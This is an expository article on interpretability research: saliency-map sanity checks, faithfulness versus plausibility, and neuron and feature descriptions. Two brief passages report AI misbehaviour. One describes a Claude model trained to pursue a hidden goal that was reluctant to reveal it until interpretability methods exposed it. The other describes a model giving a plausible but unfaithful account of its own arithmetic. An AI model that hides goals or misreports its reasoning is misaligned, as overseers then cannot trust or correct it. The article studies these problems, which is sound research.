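# When people inspecting interpretability results and the metrics disagree

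## What is inspected, what is measured, and how the two can disagree

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers called activations and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer transforms the activations using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers design the training process but don't set the weights by hand, so a finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every number in it, but it is hard to work out what those numbers do.

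Researchers judge a proposed explanation in two ways. In inspection, a person looks at the output of an interpretability method, such as a heatmap or diagram, and asks whether it makes sense. In measurement, a researcher scores the explanation, or changes something in the network and checks whether the result fits. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is often hard to tell a true explanation of a network component from one that merely sounds right. They want researchers to treat any first description of a component as a hypothesis, and say the field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

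### What people look at

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input whose bright areas are meant to mark the parts that mattered to the network's output. Many saliency methods compute the brightness from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the example of a cat photograph whose saliency map is brightest on the ears. A viewer concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears.

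Other methods describe the network's parts. A "feature" is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, usually as a neuron (a single number in a layer's activations) or as a direction in the activations (a fixed mixture of many neurons). Because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a latent and treat it as a candidate feature. To find out what a neuron or latent stands for, a person collects the passages of text that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share.

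It can be hard to see what a feature's examples have in common. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, with a close relative of the SAE. One of their 30 million features responded to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Its examples also included a table of astronomical observation times and a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, dated 1995. The citation involves a sum of this kind, because 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, makes 1995. The year the model had to predict therefore ends in 5, just as 6 + 9 does.

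Attention patterns are particular to transformers, the design behind most current language models. An attention head is a transformer component that moves information between positions in a text. For every token (a word or a piece of one), the head sets a weight on each token up to that point, and software can display these weights as a grid. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how an "induction head" handles the text A B C A B. At the second B, the head puts its weight on C, the token that followed B the last time, and the model predicts C. Someone who sees this weight as a bright cell in the grid can guess the rule. But to find C in a small two-layer transformer, the induction head relies on a head in the earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position.

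Those two heads form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit diagram shows it as boxes and arrows. Lindsey and colleagues made one for a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin" to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. An arrow runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" lead to "say Austin". Making such a diagram takes a good deal of human judgement. Software prunes the weaker connections, and then researchers label the features from their examples and group them by hand. Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the results "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

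### What researchers measure

A faithfulness metric is meant to measure how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers usually calculate it by changing the input or the network and recording how the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe two versions for heatmaps over text. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when the researcher erases the words that the heatmap ranks highest. Sufficiency is how much of the prediction remains when the researcher keeps only those words. Both measures assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse.

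For circuits, Barez and colleagues define similar quantities from a score M for the model's performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(model with the circuit disabled) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(model with everything except the circuit disabled) / M(intact model)

Ideally both would be close to 1 for a small circuit. Barez and colleagues report that this rarely happens and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

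A common metric for latents is the auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a written description of a neuron or latent predicts when it activates. One language model writes the description from the examples that activate the latent most strongly. Another uses the description to predict activations on new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Versions that need less compute have the second model pick out the passages or words that activate the latent. A high score means that the description fits the text on which the latent is active, but the score does not test whether the rest of the network uses the latent.

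A sanity check is a test that any valid explanation method should pass. One kind applies the method to a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, to see what the method produces when there is nothing to find. A network with random weights can serve as the null model, since it has learned nothing. If a method draws much the same heatmap for the random network as for the trained one, the heatmap cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

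Causal interventions change a network's internal activations while it runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components of a language model supply the answer "Rome" when it completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input. If the model then stops answering "Rome", the component mattered, but it may not be what supplies the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location. Disrupting any of this information can also change the answer.

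Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input, to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" means the activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information is.

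The output usually falls between the two answers, so researchers often report the fraction of the gap between the runs that the patch covers. Suppose the model scores "Rome" 4 points above "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt and 4 points below it on the Louvre prompt. A patch that reduces the lead of "Rome" from 4 points to 2 has covered 2 of the 8 points between the runs, or 25%.

A patch tests only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaced the Louvre prompt, the same procedure would locate where the model handles language. A patch or ablation that changes little is also hard to interpret, because some networks contain backup attention heads that take up a task only when a researcher disables the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that backups made up for about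 70% of the lost effect.

Inspection and intervention can give different answers about the same activation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that displays each internal state as the words closest to it and lets a user drag a state from one run into another. In one example, the tool lists "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, so a user might reasonably label the state "France". Yet dragging it into the Colosseum run changes the completion from "Rome" to "Paris", which shows that the state held enough information to determine the city even though the tool ranked the country higher.

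### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separate words for two qualities that the literature often confuses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and most people would accept the explanation. But when the researchers traced the activations, they found that one pathway produced a rough estimate, "near 92", while a parallel pathway worked out that the last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. The model's explanation was therefore plausible but unfaithful. The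 researchers' account is faithful, as far as the experiments go, though hardly anyone would have guessed it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the gap. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people write, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the possibility that training on human feedback also works against faithful self-explanation.

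An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would get better at knowing when to trust the model, because highlighted punctuation looks silly, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

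Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation. They seem right that a person's sense that an explanation fits cannot prove that it does, but a person's puzzlement may still be a useful warning. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers rely on proxies, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation exists, since any simplified account of a model loses information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

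### Conflict in two directions, and agreement that misleads

Sometimes an explanation convinces the person inspecting it but fails the test. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to vivid graphics, which can give viewers a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not they represent the network faithfully. A heatmap that highlights a cat's ears fits what the viewer already knows about cats, which is easy to mistake for knowledge of the network. Sharkey and colleagues list several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Still, a failed test does not automatically refute the explanation, because a backup head can make an important component look unimportant by compensating for it.

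In other cases the test passes and the person finds the result unreadable or wrong. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A heatmap that highlighted the fingers would look wrong even though it was correct. Similarly, the citation to *Polymer* looks out of place in a list about sums, but when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the year the model predicted changed from 1995 to 1998. Other results are too big to take in. Anthropic reports that its researchers need a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words.

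It is worse when inspection and the metric both give favourable results and both mislead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the latents from the random networks earned auto-interpretability scores similar to those from the trained ones. A person could read such a latent's examples, see a pattern and find that the score agreed, without learning from either that the network had learned nothing. The pattern may well be real, since many regularities in text pass through even a random network. The mistake is to credit it to training, and it took a null model, the random network, to expose that mistake. Agreement between the reader and the score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend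 on which pieces of text activate the latent.

### Interpretability as evidence of safety

These mistakes matter more when a developer offers interpretability results as evidence that a model is safe. Such results can be informative. Anthropic describes an experiment on a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but interpretability methods found features related to it. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk in the field. They describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. Features with harmless-looking descriptions could still contribute, but the team never tested them. Because the team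 chose what to measure by inspection, its measurements could not correct the inspection's mistakes. Barez and colleagues would have the team state how much it covered, for instance that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. Coverage is often low. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

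## Saliency maps that look the same when the network's weights are random

By 2018 researchers had many methods for drawing saliency maps and often chose between them by how good the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the pictures depended on what the network had learned. They drew a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and drew the map again. For some popular methods the second map looked the same as the first. In one example, using an X-ray for estimating a child's age from their bones, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and an untrained one.

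### How each method draws its map

An image classifier gives every class a score. To make a saliency map, a researcher picks one class and measures how its score S responds to the pixels. The simplest map is the gradient itself, whose value at pixel i is

∂S / ∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. Software finds the gradient by backpropagation, which starts at the score and works back through the layers to the image. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and several of the other methods are attempts to clean them up.

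Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ × ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients, a similar method, averages the gradient over a series of images that run from a baseline, usually plain black, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel's values in the real image and the baseline.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes backward through ReLUs, which many image networks contain. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive for that image. Guided Backpropagation also removes any negative gradient that reaches a ReLU. The resulting maps are crisp, but they no longer show the network's true gradient.

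Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter k in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, Aᵏ, that records how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get a weight αₖ for that filter. It then adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values:

Grad-CAM map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

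Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap that highlights part of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and redrew the map, then did the same to each earlier layer in turn until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The fully random network is the same kind of null model that Heap and colleagues later used on sparse autoencoders.

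In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels at random and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, because it has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

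The researchers used four measures of similarity to compare maps. The first two use Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One version keeps the signs, since a pixel can count for or against a class, and the other uses absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. When the researchers compared gradient-based maps with random noise, every measure was within 0.005 of zero, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

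### Which methods passed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network was random. On shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat, but it still gave positive importance to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted it. A replication on images and text, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that backpropagates the gradient unmodified responded to random weights.

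Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random. SSIM, the edge measure and the correlation of absolute values also showed a strong resemblance to the original maps. But when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The result for these two methods therefore depended on whether the metric included the sign, which a person can't see in a map that shows only brightness.

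### A digit on a black background

Handwritten digits show why. MNIST digits are white on black, and a black pixel has the value zero. Gradient times input multiplies by the pixel's value, so the map is exactly zero across the background whatever the weights are. Only the digit's own pixels can light up, and the map takes the shape of the digit. Here is an invented row of five pixels that crosses one stroke:

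| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two gradients are very different. But if the software displays absolute values, both maps show a bright stroke on a dark background, and their rank correlation is 0.875. The correlation is this high because both maps are zero at the same pixels. The maps rank the two pixels where the networks could make a difference in opposite order. With the signs kept, the correlation over the whole row is −0.25.

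This objection came up before the main paper appeared. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported that integrated gradients gave similar maps for trained and random networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in a paper with the same title preceded by *A Note about*. They pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their places. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps levelled off at about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random numbers had a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the digit. When they kept the signs and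 included all pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly thus overturned the claim that integrated gradients ignores the weights. They did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy, and their reply supports the warning about visual inspection. Software that drops the signs merges evidence for a class with evidence against it. The values of an integrated-gradients map add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This total shrinks towards zero as the network becomes random, but software that stretches every map to full brightness hides the change. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative pixels in separate channels. In their pictures drawn this way, parts of a figure 8 flip from positive to negative as the layers become random. They add that nobody yet knew how viewers would interpret such differences.

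### Edges and image recovery

Photographs have few pure black pixels, so the outline of the junco needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

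Adebayo and colleagues analysed the resemblance in a very small network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose corresponding neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, these ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes and the edge stands out for almost any filter. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and warn of confirmation bias when a person takes highlighted edges for an explanation. For example, the outline of a bird fits the answer "bird", but it would appear even if the network had learned nothing about birds.

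Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a more specific account of Guided Backpropagation. They proved that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image. The argument goes patch by patch:

1. A filter w affects the map at an image patch y only if it responds to the patch, that is, if w · y > 0.
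2. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond to y all lean towards it. When one averages them, their other components cancel and the average points along y. It is a copy of the patch.
3. In ordinary backpropagation, each filter arrives multiplied by a gradient from the layer above. In a random network this is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and the map is noise.
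4. Guided Backpropagation deletes the negative gradients. The copies now add up, and the image reappears.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial because the filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. The map therefore looks like a cleaned-up drawing of the main object. To test whether this drawing reflected the network's decision, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also compared maps of the same image for two different classes, across 10,000 ImageNet images. The two maps differed much less with Guided Backpropagation than with the plain gradient.

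### Whether the choice of images decided the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task confounds the weight test, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. We therefore can't judge the method from a match between the two maps. They suspect that ImageNet has a milder version of this problem, because its photographs tend to show one centred object.

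They therefore built tasks for which they knew the right map and expected a random network to give a different one. In the first, a network had to tell whether a digit was missing its bottom half. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit, and another learned to identify the added shape. In the third, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. In the espresso and baboon example, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, whereas the random network's map covered both photographs.

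This overturns the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the network. It does not refute Nie and colleagues, who compared classes within one network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. If a network has learned to filter out baboons, a map that partially recovers the image can omit the baboon and still reveal little about why the network chose "espresso" over "banana". The new evidence is also limited to example maps that the researchers compared by eye, though knowing the right answer makes that comparison safer than usual. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation method should depend on the network, but they argue that this requirement may be too weak to help anyone choose a method, because both methods they tested meet it when the tasks are suitable.

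### What randomising from the top leaves intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two metrics. The weight test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In their occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and records how far the prediction falls, Guided Backpropagation did much better than all three. So did several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions.

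They found that the weight test rewards noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, which leaves only the small constant on top. A method that produced pure static would therefore get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks are partly noise of this kind, so some of their apparent success may have had nothing to do with the weights.

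Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the water behind a fish, no upper layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the water dark in both cases. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance under random weights of overtaking a positive contribution from the stronger. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry activations around a layer unchanged, randomising a single convolution left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map changed very little, as a faithful map should in that case.

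These results undermine any ranking of methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues would keep the weight test only as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect the map. They concede that occlusion is imperfect too, since blurred patches make images unlike those the network was trained on. Their argument about trained lower layers is also weaker once every layer is random. In the 2018 tests, Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same after every layer had been randomized, and image recovery remains the best explanation.

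Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version starts from the bottom layer and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. The other does not compare maps with each other at all. It measures each map's entropy, which is higher when the values are more spread out and disordered, and calculates

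(entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

This measure is based on the idea that a faithful map should become less orderly when the network does. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 order. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no check, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In a few settings a random map still slightly outranked a real method, so the repaired test does not rank methods reliably either.

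### The test in 2025 and 2026

Randomisation has become a routine check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of metrics for explanations, lists versions of the check that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the weight and label randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

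Results from one network do not always carry over to another. Grad-CAM passed the random-weight check on convolutional networks in 2018, but *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports near-zero sensitivity for Grad-CAM on two vision transformers in checks that scramble weights or pixels.

The layers a researcher chooses to randomise can also decide the verdict. For a network that detects crop diseases, *FedXCrop* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. The figures are rank correlations with the original map:

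| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But the correlation did not stay high when the whole network was random, as it should have if the image alone had produced the map. Most of the similarity seems more likely to come from the trained early layers, which Binder and colleagues identified as a source of it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) found an even larger gap. Randomising one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92, while randomising every layer from the top down to that one left 0.02.

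The similarity measure matters just as much. Smooth maps have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared its method's maps before and after full randomisation and got a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure. It relies instead on two other measures: the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 11%, against about 10% expected by chance.

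One improvement is to measure how much similarity to expect when there is nothing to find, as Sundararajan and Taly did when they arrived at 0.42. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather-forecasting network by randomising the weights five times and comparing the resulting integrated-gradients maps with each other and with the trained network's map. The random networks' maps always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's map. *GNN-VIEW* also compared the maps with the input itself and found almost no similarity in their spatial patterns, which guards against the problem of the digit on a black background.

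*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures the calculation behind a saliency map rather than the map itself. Backpropagation reaches each pixel by many routes through the network, and the map adds these routes together. The new measure compares how two networks distribute importance over the routes, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. When every layer of a vision transformer was random, its distance from the original network was about as large as the distance between two unrelated random networks. Yet the maps from one form of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. Adding up the routes hid much of the change in the calculation, so a person who saw only the heatmaps could still mistake one network for the other.

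## Neurons and features that seem to stand for one concept

A saliency map concerns a single input. To describe a part of the network itself, researchers usually name a neuron or latent after the inputs that activate it most. If the top ten or twenty inputs all mention bridges, researchers call it "bridge". This method is quick and often turns up striking patterns. But these inputs are a tiny part of what the neuron or latent responds to, and sorting by activation guarantees that they are unusual.

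A neuron's weaker activations can have a different subject from its strongest ones. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe a neuron in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Anyone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow neuron. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that latents commonly have a clear focus in their strongest activations and get noisier in weaker ones. One latent whose top examples concern the space shuttle also responds to "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space, and to "enterprise" where it means an aircraft carrier.

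### Precision and recall

A unit may activate on inputs that don't contain the concept it is named after, or fail to activate on inputs that do. The first error lowers precision, the share of the unit's activations in which the concept is present. The second lowers recall, the share of the concept's appearances on which the unit is active.

In an invented example, a researcher has named a latent "suspension bridges" and run the model on 100,000 passages, 200 of which mention a suspension bridge.

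| Activation, as a share of the latent's maximum | Passages | Passages that mention a suspension bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 20 | 20 |
| 50–75% | 80 | 70 |
| 25–50% | 200 | 40 |
| Above 0 but below 25% | 700 | 20 |
| Silent | 99,000 | 50 |

The latent is active on 1,000 passages, and 150 of them mention a suspension bridge:

precision = 150 / 1,000 = 15%

recall = 150 / 200 = 75%

Someone who read the top 20 passages would find a suspension bridge in every one and might suppose that precision was 100%. They would learn nothing about recall, because the 50 passages that the latent missed aren't in the list. Counting only activations above half the maximum would raise precision to 90% (90 out of 100) but lower recall to 45% (90 out of 200).

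A researcher therefore needs both precision and recall, or one measure that is sensitive to both kinds of failure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested common measures by deleting some of a concept's labels from the test data or adding more. A sound measure should fall in both cases. One of precision and recall never fell when labels were added, and the other fell less than half the time when labels were deleted. On a network that recognises places, the correlation between the labels and the activations fell at least 99% of the time in both tests.

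### One neuron, several datasets

The top examples also depend on which collection of text the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for BERT, a language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about what a song meant. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

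To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, two Wikipedia datasets and the novels through BERT. They represented each sentence by the 768 activations that BERT's last layer produces at a marker in front of the sentence. They then put together sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron, some held the ten that scored highest along a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons), and the rest held ten picked at random. Two annotators judged whether each set contained a pattern, meaning a property shared by at least three of the sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not which kind of set they were reading.

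| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, in the sense that two people could see them and random sentences seldom had them. But they rarely carried over to other text, and the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions also looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent something.

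Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy from its activations alone. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

The second cause explains why there is a pattern at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences at the edge of a region are often neighbours with a common topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a set's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two groups of distances overlapped by 0.026 on average for sets with a pattern and by 0.010 for sets without one. The difference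 fits the explanation, but both overlaps are small, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The third cause is that the annotators differed. One found patterns in 56% of the directions they judged, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some directions had a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's range into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next in all four datasets. Chance would produce a steady trend in a single dataset only 1.7% of the time, and almost never in all four. The words that most often showed these trends included "can", "is" and "was", which few people reading ten sentences would identify as their theme.

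### Testing written descriptions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and gave each description an auto-interpretability score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the descriptions of 300 neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampling from the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

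To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description, put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fitted the description. Recall was 64% and precision was 50%. (The paper uses the two terms the other way round.) One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The descriptions still contained some information. Descriptions paired with their own neurons scored 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while randomly paired ones scored zero.

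These descriptions had earned high scores because of which passages they were tested on. The original score used ten passages, five that contained the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

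They also used activation patching to test whether the model uses the neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and patched both single neurons and groups. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better.

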